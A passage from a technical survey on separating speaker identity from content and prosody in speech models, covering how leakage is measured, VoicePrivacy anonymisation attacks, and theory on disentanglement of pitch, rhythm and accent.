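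Small codebooks tend to lose prosody, and this has become a research problem in itself. Sanders, Li and colleagues note that quantising the activations of models like HuBERT often discards prosody and emotion, and that larger codebooks recover some of this, but inefficiently. They propose separate codebooks for slices, speech sounds, words and whole utterances, reasoning that emphasis on a word is easier to store once per word than fifty times a second. *SDP-Codec: A Speaker-Decoupled Speech Codec with Pitch Injection* (June 2026) takes pitch out of the main code and supplies it separately. Singing conversion still uses bottlenecks too, as in *Controllable Singing Style Conversion with Boundary-Aware Information Bottleneck* (2026).

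Information about the source speaker still leaks into converted speech. Reducing this leakage was a main aim of *Towards Better Disentanglement in Non-Autoregressive Zero-Shot Expressive Voice Conversion* (Akti, Nguyen and Waibel, 2025), even though its system already represented content with discrete units. When Zheng and colleagues plotted FreeCodec's codes for 20 speakers in two dimensions, the content codes showed no visible grouping by speaker, but the prosody codes of some speakers formed clusters.

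## How was leakage between speech factors measured?

The plots of FreeCodec's codes are one way to look for speaker information in a code that shouldn't contain it. Researchers have also trained classifiers on such codes, estimated how much information two codes share, and traced a classifier's decisions back to its inputs. Others have tested the converted audio on speech recognisers, listeners and attackers. These methods can give very different results for the same system, because each detects only the leakage that its classifier or listener can use.

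### Classifiers trained on the content code

The most common test, which AutoVC's designers used, is to train a classifier to name the speaker from the content code. The result depends heavily on how one runs the test. Kwon, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in Your Voice*, and Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Voice Style Transfer via Disentangled Representation Learning*, both used AutoVC as a baseline for their own systems, which gives three measurements of the same design:

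| Test of AutoVC's code | Speakers | Chance | Scored on new recordings? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 40 | 2.5% | no | 12.0% |
| Kwon and colleagues | 99 | 1% | yes | 3.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | not stated | not stated | apparently not | 9.5% |

The 8.1% that Yuan and colleagues report for their own system, IDE-VC, is hard to interpret without a chance level. The dataset they used has 109 speakers. If their classifier had to choose among all of them, chance was 0.9%, and 8.1% is about nine times that. If it had to choose among ten, as in a plot in the same paper, chance was 10%, and 8.1% would indicate no leakage.

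Scoring on new recordings matters because a network with enough weights can memorise which code came from which speaker, and so reach 100% on its training recordings even if the codes are pure noise. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by setting aside a tenth of each speaker's recordings. Their system scored 1.1%, almost exactly chance, though only for speakers whose voices it had trained on.

A low score may also mean that the classifier was too weak. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. For speaker A the two signs always agree, and for speaker B they always differ. The code identifies the speaker perfectly, but a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time, because no straight line separates the two speakers' codes. A network with one small hidden layer can classify them all correctly. So a classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on the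 speaker information in the code.

More recent tests still find a good deal of leakage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, built a system that disguises a speaker's voice in real time, using features from a speech recogniser as its content code. They took the mean and standard deviation of the features over each recording and trained a linear probe on 80% of the recordings of 40 speakers. On the other 20%, the probe identified the speaker correctly 28.75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. For the content code of an earlier system, Stream-Voice-Anon, the figure was 32.50%. The recordings came from audiobooks, and those by the same reader often share a microphone or a book's vocabulary, so the probe may have relied partly on these cues.

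### Estimates of mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, without reference to any particular classifier. For a speaker code s and a content code c, it is

I(s; c) = E[ log ( p(s, c) / (p(s) p(c)) ) ]

where E is the average over recordings, p(s, c) is the probability of the two codes occurring together, and p(s) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. It is zero exactly when the codes are independent. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits.

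A classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. If a classifier of K equally common speakers has an error rate e, then by Fano's inequality the code's information about the speaker is at least

log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For the probe of Kim and colleagues, K is 40 and e is 0.7125, so the features contain at least 0.69 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify a speaker.

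Showing that a code is clean requires an upper bound on leakage, which is harder to obtain because nobody knows the probabilities involved. Yuan and colleagues start from a bound that uses p(s|c), the probability of a speaker code given a content code. The bound is the average of log p(s|c) over real pairs, in which both codes come from the same recording, minus its average over all possible pairings. If the content code helps predict the speaker code, real pairs get higher probabilities than mismatched ones and the difference is positive.

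Since p(s|c) is unknown, Yuan and colleagues trained a small network, q, to approximate it. The network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. They trained IDE-VC's encoders to lower the estimated bound, alternating between updates to q and the encoders.

The estimate is an upper bound only if q is a good approximation. If q had learned nothing, it would predict the same distribution for every content code. The two averages would then be equal and the estimate would be zero, however much information the codes shared. The encoders are also trained to make the estimate small, which favors storing speaker information in forms that q models poorly. Adversarial training against a speaker classifier has the same weakness.

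The estimate also measures only what the content code shares with the speaker *code*, which may not include everything that identifies a speaker. If the speaker code omits a person's accent, the content code could carry the accent while the mutual information between the two codes stayed at zero.

Training with the bound had a modest effect. A separate speaker encoder assigned 92.2% of IDE-VC's conversions to the target speaker, compared with 89.4% when Yuan and colleagues trained the system without it. Their direct evidence for separation was a classifier's accuracy, which was 8.1% for IDE-VC, 9.5% for AutoVC and 19.0% for another system, AdaIN-VC. They trained that classifier on the test set, so this evidence still had the problems of classifiers.

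### Attribution shares

Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, object that accuracy is only an indirect measure of the speaker information in a code. They propose to measure what share of a classifier's evidence comes from the content code. Their classifier receives two inputs side by side: the content activations of a speech model, averaged over the recording, and a list of 192 numbers from a network built to recognise speakers. It learns to name 40 speakers and reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. A method called SHAP then gives each input number a credit φ for its contribution to the decision. The residual is

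R = Σ|φ| over the content inputs ÷ Σ|φ| over all inputs

ContentVec, which was trained to remove speaker information, had the lowest residual of the models tested, at 5.47%. HuBERT Large had the highest, 18.82% at layer 21, compared with 11.02% at layer 18.

These figures describe what one classifier relied on, which can differ from what the activations contain. If both inputs identify every speaker perfectly, a classifier that uses only the speaker input gives a residual of 0%, and one that uses both equally gives 50%, although the content activations are the same. ContentVec's low residual is therefore compatible with a lot of leakage. As Li and colleagues note, earlier work had identified speakers from ContentVec's activations with 37.7% accuracy, down from 73.7% before its special training.

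Li and colleagues added random noise to the layer-21 activations, adding more to numbers whose attribution was further from the average. At the strongest setting, the residual fell to 0.00%, while the word error rate of a recogniser that used the activations rose only from 2.11% to 2.30%. At a weaker setting, the residual was 2.21% and the word error rate was 2.16%.

But the paper doesn't describe retraining the classifier after the noise was added, or report speaker accuracy on new recordings. The old classifier had learned to use certain numbers, and the noise was heaviest on numbers chosen from its attributions. A new classifier, trained on noisy activations, could learn to ignore the noisiest numbers and identify the speaker from the rest. An exact zero is also odd, since content inputs that have any weight in a network would normally receive some attribution.

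The problem is clearer with the same paper's second filter, which multiplies the ten activations with the largest attributions, out of 1,024, by a constant. According to the published figures, a constant of 0.99 cut the residual from 18.82% to 4.65%, while 0.58 cut it only to 10.07%. Something other than a loss of speaker information must have lowered these scores, because dividing by the same constant restores the original activations exactly. The noise filter may have removed some of that information, but showing this would require a retrained classifier.

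### Tests on the converted audio

Tests of a code can miss leakage that reaches the listener by another route, so researchers also test the finished audio. For the word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the converted recording, and a program counts its mistakes:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If the speaker said "turn left at the old mill" and the recogniser output "turn left at old mill road", there is one deletion and one insertion for six spoken words, so the word error rate is 33%.

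The word error rate measures how well a system preserves the content, but not whether it changes the speaker's voice, so a system that returned the original recording untouched would do very well. Word error rates also don't always agree with how intelligible listeners find the speech, according to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 competition in disguising voices.

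The equal error rate (EER) measures how well a program can tell who is speaking. A speaker verifier turns each recording into a list of numbers and gives every pair of recordings a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the verifier classifies the pair as coming from the same person. Raising the threshold makes it accept fewer false matches but miss more true ones. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-speaker pairs it rejects equals the share of different-speaker pairs it accepts. If 8 of 100 same-speaker pairs fall below that threshold and 80 of 1,000 different-speaker pairs lie above it, the EER is 8%.

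An EER of 0% means the verifier makes no mistakes, and 50% means it does no better than guessing, whatever the number of speakers. A higher EER therefore means the original speaker is better hidden. The EER was 4.6% on the unprocessed test recordings of the 2024 challenge.

For prosody, a common measure is the correlation between the pitch contours of the source and the converted speech, which ignores any overall shift or scaling. For example, contours of 100, 120 and 110 hertz and of 200, 240 and 220 hertz have a correlation of 1, although one voice is an octave higher. The correlation can also stay high when many of the words are wrong, as Vevo's results showed. The 2022 VoicePrivacy Challenge required a correlation above 0.3, but the organisers dropped the measure in 2024 because they considered it not informative or reliable enough.

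Listeners can judge whether leakage is noticeable. In *TVTSyn*, Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that converts voices with a delay of less than a tenth of a second. They asked 20 listeners whether each conversion sounded closer to the source speaker or the target. The listeners chose the target 74.33% of the time, more often than for any of the three competing systems. They rated the quality at 3.82 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.84 for real recordings.

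Quamer and colleagues got an even more favourable result from an automatic comparison. Using standard speaker recognition networks, they found that the converted speech was about as similar to its source speaker as recordings of two different people are to each other, so by that measure the conversion had removed the speaker's identity. However, both the listeners and the networks had learned to recognise voices from ordinary speech, not from TVTSyn's conversions.

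### Attackers who retrain

The VoicePrivacy initiative, which has run public competitions since 2020, tests systems against attackers who do have that practice. Competitors build anonymisation systems, which hide the speaker's identity but keep the words and, in recent editions, the emotion. An attacker has recordings of a speaker and tries to decide whether an anonymised recording comes from the same person.

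Attackers differ in how much they know. The "ignorant" attacker in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) uses a speaker recognition network trained on ordinary speech and doesn't adapt it. A "lazy-informed" attacker knows the anonymisation method but still uses a verifier trained on ordinary speech. A "semi-informed" attacker has a copy of the anonymisation system and uses it to train a new verifier.

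In the 2024 challenge, the semi-informed attack had three steps:

1. The attacker runs the anonymiser on a training set of 104,014 recordings by 921 speakers, and trains a verifier to recognise the original speakers from the results.
2. The attacker anonymises the known recordings of each person of interest as well, so that they resemble the recordings under attack, and averages the verifier's outputs for each person.
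3. The attacker compares this average with the verifier's output for each anonymised recording, and applies a threshold to the similarity.

In the first step, the anonymiser picks a new target voice for each recording, as *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains. If all of one person's recordings were given the same new voice, the verifier could succeed in training by recognising that voice, without learning anything about the traces of the original speaker.

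Kim and colleagues compared five systems that work in real time under the 2024 rules. The table gives the EER for each attacker.

| System | Verifier trained on ordinary speech | Verifier retrained on the system's output |
|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 47.55% | 14.57% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 47.19% | 15.92% |
| StreamVoiceAnon+ | 48.98% | 18.30% |
| DarkStream | 47.26% | 21.83% |
| LiveAnon | 48.75% | 32.28% |

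All five systems look close to perfect when tested against the uninformed attacker, but the retrained attacker could match TVTSyn's output to the original speaker with about 85% of its decisions correct. The uninformed attacker's error rates are also too close together to rank the systems. They lie within two points of each other, while the retrained attacker's differ by almost 18. Probe accuracy on the content code was also a poor guide to how the systems fared against the retrained attacker. It differed by less than four points between LiveAnon and Stream-Voice-Anon, but LiveAnon's EER against that attacker was twice as high.

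Even a retrained verifier may be a weak attacker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to attack seven anonymisation systems from the 2024 competition. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% in relative terms. For six of the seven systems, the best attacker was a verifier that already recognised speakers well from earlier training and was then adapted to the anonymised speech, whereas the standard attacker was trained from scratch. Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the earlier evaluation had overestimated the protection, although the best anonymisation systems still had EERs above 25%.

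The latest edition builds this lesson into its rules. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, describe an attacker that first trains on about 9,000 hours of speech from a range of voice conversion systems, and then on the output of the system under attack. Four of the 2024 baseline systems are in the new edition as well. B2 barely hid the speaker in either year, and the EERs of the other three are much lower than before:

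| Baseline system | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| B2, which only shifts the formants by signal processing | about 6% | about 5% |
| B3, which resynthesises speech from a phonetic transcript | about 26% | about 17% |
| B4, a language model that generates audio codes | about 31% | about 14% |
| B5, with a quantised content code | about 34% | about 21% |

The new rules also include pairs of a man and a woman, which are usually easier to tell apart, so the stronger attacker may not explain the whole fall. But B4 also went from protecting speakers better than B3 in 2024 to protecting them worse in 2026, so a ranking of systems by leakage can depend on which attacker is used.

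Training on converted voices seems to help an attacker even without access to the particular system. LiveAnon's EER against the lazy-informed attacker was 48.75% under the 2024 rules and 26.08% under the 2026 rules. When the 2026 attacker was retrained on LiveAnon's output, the EER fell to 17.99%.

### Why a t-SNE plot is weak evidence

Many papers on voice conversion support a claim of separation with a t-SNE plot. The t-SNE algorithm takes points with many dimensions, such as the content codes of a few hundred recordings, and arranges them on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The researcher colours each point by speaker. The codes contain speaker information if the colours form clumps, and researchers often conclude that it is gone if the colours are mixed.

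This conclusion doesn't follow, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, and which codes are neighbours depends mostly on the largest differences between them. As an invented example, suppose a code has 64 numbers. The first 63 vary with the words spoken, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the last is +1 for speaker A and −1 for speaker B. The squared distance between two recordings is the sum of the squared differences in each number, so the words contribute 63 × 200 = 12,600 on average and a change of speaker contributes 4. Speaker identity therefore has almost no effect on which recordings are neighbours, and the colours in the plot are thoroughly mixed, even though a linear probe can identify the speaker every time from the last number.

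Quamer and colleagues plotted TVTSyn's content codes at four stages. Before the bottleneck, each speaker's recordings formed a tight clump. After the bottleneck and quantisation, the clumps were much looser, and the paper concludes that both steps "substantially reduce speaker leakage". But removing these steps hardly changed how similar the system's output was to the source speaker, and a retrained attacker reached an EER of 14.57% against the complete system. The content code is all that TVTSyn takes from the source recording during conversion, so the traces that the attacker used must have passed through it, perhaps partly in the timing of the words.

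Yuan and colleagues likewise describe IDE-VC's content codes for 10 speakers as "indistinguishable" in a t-SNE plot, and conclude that the encoder eliminated speaker information. The plot shows only that speaker identity doesn't dominate the distances between codes. Visible clustering by speaker is more informative. FreeCodec's plots are therefore reasonable evidence that its prosody codes carry speaker information, but poor evidence that its content codes don't.

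### What a sound leakage test needs

The first requirement is to train the classifier or attacker after the processing, on data processed in exactly the same way as the test data. Even small differences matter, as in one of the strongest entries in the 2024 challenge, which had an EER of 40.4% but used different randomisation to anonymise its training and test data. The organisers warned that this could weaken the attacker and make the protection look better than it was.

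Leakage should be tested with several attackers, including non-linear and pretrained ones, and judged by the most successful. Tomashenko and colleagues define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers. In practice, this is the lowest rate found so far, so a later attacker could still lower any good score.

The test recordings must be new to the attacker, and the words in them shouldn't reveal who is speaking. One entry in the Attacker Challenge was trained on text alone. If all the speakers read the same sentences, an attacker can't use the words to tell them apart.

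A leakage figure is also hard to interpret without a chance level, the result on unprocessed speech, and some measure of uncertainty. The English test set of the VoicePrivacy challenges has 997 same-speaker pairs. Even if these were independent, an EER of 18% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between LiveAnon's 17.99% and B5's 18.55% under the 2026 rules could easily be due to chance. Averages can also hide large differences between people. On the original recordings of the 2024 challenge, the EER was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men.

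The test should cover everything that reaches the output, as two of the multilingual baselines in the plan by Miao and colleagues show. Both transcribe the speech and synthesise it again in a new voice, so a test of the content code would find very little of the speaker's voice in it. One also passes on the original timing and randomly altered versions of the original pitch and loudness, and its EER averages 11.81% across four languages. The other lets the synthesiser choose all three, and its EER is 40.54%.

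Finally, the test has to measure how well the processing preserved the factors it was meant to keep. The entry with the best privacy in 2024 transcribed each recording and read the text out in another voice. Its EER was 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%, and its word error rate was only 3.75%. But an emotion recogniser's average accuracy across four emotions fell from 71% on the original speech to 30.6% on the output, where guessing would give 25%.

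## When does the factorisation of speech succeed, and why does prosody resist it?

The transcribing anonymiser of 2024 showed that words can be separated from a voice. Prosody, which carries much of the emotion that this system lost, is harder to separate from the speaker's identity. Theoretical work on when a network can recover the factors behind its data helps explain the difference.

### Recordings alone are not enough

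Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a method which sees only the data cannot be sure of separating independent factors. A small invented example shows why. Suppose that two numbers determine every recording, one for the speaker (z₁) and one for the content (z₂), and that each follows a standard bell curve, independently of the other. Now define two new numbers:

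u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These also follow independent bell curves, and anyone who knows them can work out z₁ and z₂, so they describe every recording just as completely. But they mix the factors, so if the content stays at 1 while the speaker changes from 1 to −1, u₁ falls from 1.41 to 0 and u₂ from 0 to −1.41.

The pairs z₁, z₂ and u₁, u₂ would produce the same recordings equally often, so a method that receives only recordings can't determine which pair contains the true factors. It would return the same code in either case, and a code that separates one pair mixes the other. Locatello and colleagues showed that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors has infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on every original one.

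The theorem does not rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have a structure that leads some models to the right solution. Success then depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, and neither assumption can come from the recordings alone.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate factors without labels. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in separation scores. Method and regularisation strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Good models were also hard to identify without labels. When they took settings that had scored well on one dataset and measure and applied them to others, the result equalled or beat a randomly chosen model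 only 54.9% of the time.

SpeechSplit had a similar problem with its bottleneck widths. Its designers judged the candidate widths by eye, so their knowledge of speech took the place of a label.

### What labels and altered examples add

A speaker label removes much of the ambiguity because the speaker code has to match it, but it doesn't fully determine the content code. Suppose two speakers, A and B, say "pa" and "ba" equally often. An encoder could give A's "pa" the same code as B's "ba", and A's "ba" the same code as B's "pa". The code would contain no speaker information, and a decoder with the speaker label could rebuild every recording perfectly. Yet converting A's voice to B's would turn every "pa" into "ba". Networks tend to give similar sounds similar codes, which makes this swap unlikely, but that is again an assumption about the model.

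Pairs of examples with the same content rule out the swap. If the training data include the same "pa" in both voices, and the two versions must get the same code, A's "pa" can no longer share a code with B's "ba". von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define content as whatever the two members of a pair always share, and style as whatever may change between them. The encoder g receives an example x and an altered version x̃, and learns to minimise

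E[ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² ] − H(g(x))

where E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy of the codes, which is high when they are widely spread. If the code depended on style, some pairs would get different codes and the first term would rise. If the code dropped any content, it would be less varied than it could be, and the entropy would fall. The best code therefore contains all of the content and nothing else.

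The proof allows content and style to be dependent, but it requires that every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, that the code has exactly as many dimensions as the content, and that training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the code too few dimensions, it lost content, and when they gave it too many, the extra dimensions encoded style, much as in AutoVC's bottleneck.

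Their simulations also show that dependence between variables makes leakage hard to interpret. With five content and five style variables, all independent, a non-linear probe recovered content from the code with an R² of 1.00 and style with an R² of 0.07. When the variables within each group depended on each other, the R² for style rose to 0.37. Content and style were still independent of each other, so some style had evidently entered the code. When style also depended on content, the R² for style was 0.80. At least part of this was unavoidable, because a code that captures content perfectly lets a probe predict whatever part of style follows from content.

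Choosing the right alteration is difficult. In a second experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on altered renderings of seven kinds of object, then tested whether a probe could identify the kind of object from the code. The probe was right 42% of the time when training distorted only the colours, 14% (about chance) when it used only small crops of the images, and 100% when it combined the two. Neither alteration changes the kind of object, so in theory the code should have kept that information in all three cases. With a single alteration, the encoder apparently relied on easier cues that the alteration left unchanged, such as colour when the images were only cropped.

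Voice conversion usually has no paired recordings to learn from, only recordings sorted by speaker. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) analyses a similar setting, in which each group of data, or domain, has its own style and all domains share the same range of content. Their method requires the learned content to have the same distribution in every domain and to be independent of the learned style. If the true content and style are independent, and the styles differ enough between domains, the method recovers both. Two domains can be enough, whereas earlier proofs needed at least 2d + 1 domains for d style variables.

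One doesn't need to know the sizes of the codes in advance either, if training also keeps the style code as small as possible. Otherwise, the style code could hold everything while the content code stayed constant, and both requirements would still be met.

If each speaker is a domain, this approach treats anything whose distribution differs between speakers as style. That includes timbre, but also average pitch, habitual tempo and accent.

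*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces independence with the geometric condition that a small change in content and a small change in style must move the data in orthogonal directions. If the angle between these directions falls short of a right angle by ξ, the content code stays free of style, but content can leak into the style code, up to a limit that grows with sin ξ. Speech may not meet this condition, at least when represented as a spectrogram. A longer vocal tract lowers all the formants, and a change of vowel moves some of the same formants, so the two changes overlap.

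### Four conditions, tested on voices and words

These results suggest four conditions that help a system to separate two factors in speech:

- Something other than the code supplies or labels one of the factors.
- The factors vary on different time scales.
- Researchers can alter one factor while holding the other fixed.
- The factors are close to independent in the data.

A system doesn't need all four. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses altered examples but doesn't assume independence. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer likewise derived conditions for separating constant from changing factors in video when one influences the other (*Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement*, 2024).

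Timbre and words come close to meeting all four. Speech collections usually record who is speaking, and many include transcripts. AutoVC gets the timbre from a separate speaker encoder, and the transcribing anonymiser gets the words from a speech recogniser.

The speaker also stays the same throughout an utterance, while the sounds change several times a second. *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder* (2018) uses this difference by giving each recording one fixed code and a sequence of changing ones. In a test with 24 speakers, the changing codes contained less information about the speaker than the fixed code. *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (2021) uses the same split and explicitly assumes that the fixed and changing parts are independent. The split still requires a bottleneck. In *DiffSDA* (2025), the best separation required both a fixed code shared by all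 time steps and a narrow changing code, which limited the leakage of identity.

The difference in time scale can also work against a system, as it did in SD-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT meant to find syllables. Its training rewards the network for assigning each whole recording consistently to one category, on the basis of a single summary of the utterance. Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization*, measured how much of the uncertainty about the speaker disappears once one knows the category:

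I(speaker; category) / H(speaker) = 0.61

where I is the mutual information and H the entropy. With 32 equally common speakers, that would narrow the choice to about four. The figure may be somewhat too high, because estimates of mutual information from a limited number of recordings tend to be inflated when there are many categories. But the explanation that Komatsu and colleagues give is plausible. A summary of a whole utterance mostly keeps what stays constant, and the speaker stays constant while the words do not.

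Komatsu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a network to give matching activations, averaged over two-second stretches, to a recording and to a copy with the pitch and formants shifted from male to female or the reverse. When they altered the voices in test recordings, 19.4% of the syllable codes changed for SD-HuBERT, 16.6% for ordinary HuBERT and 9.9% for the new network. The test used the same kind of alteration as the training, which probably gave the new network an advantage. Training worked less well when the altered voices sounded unnatural. With random shifts, which could double the pitch of an already high voice, 12.2% of the codes changed.

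Timbre and words can be independent, because almost anyone can say almost any sentence. In actual datasets, though, they are often related unless everyone reads the same text.

### Pitch depends on the speaker

Pitch and speaker are related even when everyone reads the same text. In an invented example, speaker A's pitch is low 80% of the time and speaker B's is low 20% of the time. A code that records only whether the pitch is low or high would be enough to identify the speaker correctly 80% of the time, although it contains nothing about timbre. It carries 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two apart. No training method can reduce this leakage without making the pitch code less accurate.

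*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that labels for both factors don't help, because no system can faithfully encode two factors in independent subspaces if they are correlated in the training data. The paper proposes a weaker goal, that the codes share no information beyond what the true factors already share. The pitch code in the example meets this goal because it reveals nothing more about the speaker to someone who already knows the pitch.

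Training without labels can also fail to separate factors that are correlated in the data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) considers models that treat their codes as independent. If such a model gives each factor its own code, it also generates combinations that rarely occur, such as tall people with tiny feet. A model that mixes the factors can fit the data better, so training favours it. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), which tests its method on three speech datasets, notes that the assumption of independence often fails in complex signals that change over time.

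An obvious remedy is to normalise the pitch. One can write a speaker's pitch over time as

log F0(t) = m + r·d(t)

where F0 is the pitch in hertz, m the speaker's average, r the size of their pitch movements and d(t) the shape of the melody. Subtracting m puts high and low voices on the same level but leaves r in place. A voice that moves between 100 and 120 hertz covers about 3 semitones, and one that moves between 100 and 150 covers 7, whatever their averages. One could divide by r as well, but people also widen their pitch range when they are excited. From a single recording, it is impossible to tell a habitually lively speaker from a calm one who is excited, so removing r removes some of the expression too.

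Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, tested normalisation directly. They trained a prosody encoder with HuBERT's design on 11,000 hours of speech. Its input was an estimate of the sound the vocal folds produce, with everything above 1,000 hertz filtered out to hide the words. It learned to predict clusters of prosodic measurements, including pitch. In some versions, they subtracted each speaker's average pitch before forming the clusters, and in some they also trained the encoder against a speaker classifier. Afterwards they trained new classifiers on the encoder's activations to identify the speaker, phrase boundaries and stressed syllables. F1 is an accuracy score that reaches 1 when a classifier finds every case and raises no false alarms.

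| Encoder | Speaker identified | Phrase boundaries (F1) | Stressed syllables (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, final layer | 64% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Prosody encoder, neither measure | 41% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Normalised pitch only | 42% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Speaker classifier only | 22% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Both measures | 14% | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Normalisation alone did nothing to hide the speaker, probably because it changed only the encoder's prediction targets. The input still contained the speaker's pitch and voice quality, and nothing penalised the encoder for passing them on. Training against the classifier hid the speaker to some extent but degraded the prosody. Using both measures almost eliminated this degradation. A likely reason is that the clusters no longer depended on the speaker's average pitch, so the encoder could discard it and still predict the clusters.

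Even 14% is far above chance, since the test set, VoxCeleb1, has more than 1,200 speakers. Average pitch seems to be one remaining clue to the speaker's identity. A linear read-out recovered the original pitch, including its average, about as well from the encoder with both measures (a squared error of 0.025) as from the one with neither (0.027). The training recordings had no speaker labels, so Everson and Ostendorf sorted them into 1,000 groups of similar voices and used the groups as labels, which may partly explain why some speaker information remains.

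An older comparison shows the same trade-off in speech recognisers. In *Disentangling Content and Fine-Grained Prosody Information via Hybrid ASR Bottleneck Features*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one recogniser with a label for every slice of sound and another with only the sequence of symbols. The first recogniser's features kept more of the prosody, and conversions made from them sounded more natural. But a classifier also identified the speaker, among 633, from these features 68.9% of the time, against 32.2% for the second recogniser's features. Some of the difference in accuracy may be due to timbre kept along with the prosody.

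Zhao and colleagues then combined the words from one recogniser with the prosody from the other. To remove the speaker from the prosody features, they subtracted each feature's average over the recording and divided by its standard deviation. Without this step, listeners' ratings of similarity to the target voice fell from 3.75 to 2.89 out of 5. The normalisation works because timbre stays constant through a recording, so it would also remove any constant part of the expression.

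Pitch may also explain why some speakers' prosody codes clustered in FreeCodec. The low frequency bands that Zheng and colleagues used contain the pitch, though the researchers expected those bands to hold little information about the speaker.

### Rhythm depends on the words

Rhythm is tied to the words at least as closely as pitch is to the speaker. Some vowels are longer than others, stressed syllables are longer than unstressed ones, and speakers pause where the grammar allows it. This violates the independence that SpeechSplit's theorem assumes. Rhythm can't be separated from the words by time scale either, because the length of a sound changes as often as the sound does.

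Labels for prosody are also scarce. Trained annotators can mark stress and phrase boundaries, but the corpus that Everson and Ostendorf used for these tests contains only 11 hours of speech from seven radio announcers. No label for how someone spoke is as easy to obtain as a transcript of their words.

That leaves alteration, which Deng, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried in *PMVC*. They cut a recording into equal-length pieces and paired them at random. In each pair, they stretched one piece and shortened the other by the same amount, which changed the rhythm but kept the total length, the words and the timbre. The network then learned to give the original and altered versions similar content codes and different prosody codes.

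Deng and colleagues recognised that the prosody code can satisfy this goal by copying everything except the timbre, which leaves the content code empty but still allows perfect reconstruction. To prevent this, they added a network that tries to predict the content code from the prosody code, and trained the encoder to make it fail. But if rhythm depends on the words, even an ideal prosody code would allow some successful predictions, so penalising them all also removes part of the rhythm. And because the alteration changes only timing, pitch movements count as content under von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition.

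### Accent belongs to both

Accent is even harder to isolate. Like timbre, it stays the same throughout an utterance, so a difference in time scale can't separate it from the speaker. But a code that records the sounds in detail also records the accent.

In plots of TVTSyn's content codes, for example, the bottleneck and quantisation loosened the clusters formed by individual speakers, but two broader groups, native and non-native speakers of English, remained distinct. Quamer and colleagues attribute this to foreign accent, which affects the content itself. Non-native speakers may substitute one sound for another, and may carry over the even syllable timing of Spanish or Mandarin instead of using the stress-based timing of English.

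Quamer and colleagues offer only visual evidence and did not train a classifier to measure how well accent can be predicted from the codes. Their conversion tests drew native and non-native speech from separate collections. If the plotted speech also came from separate collections, differences in recording conditions may have helped separate the groups. Still, the explanation fits what phoneticians know about accents.

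It is also hard to change an accent while keeping the words and the voice. A simple formula can shift pitch and formants, but turning a Spanish accent into a Scottish one means changing particular sounds in particular words. Ordinary speech data doesn't help, because most speakers are recorded in only one accent, so the data doesn't show how the same voice would sound in another. To learn to separate the voice from the accent, a system would need recordings of people who can speak in several accents, or a tool that changes only the accent.

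## Do speech models keep speaker and content apart without being trained to?

Most of the systems described so far were trained to separate speaker from content. Self-supervised speech models usually have no such training objective, so researchers look for the two factors in the trained network, much as others look for persona directions in a language model.

### Averages at right angles

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) examined two kinds of network in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*. APC networks predict the sound a few hundredths of a second ahead, and CPC networks pick the true continuation of a recording from among false ones.

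The test recordings contained 40 speakers and 39 phones, which are single speech sounds such as the vowel in "see". Liu and colleagues averaged the activations for each speaker and for each phone. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on each set of averages to get speaker directions and phone directions.

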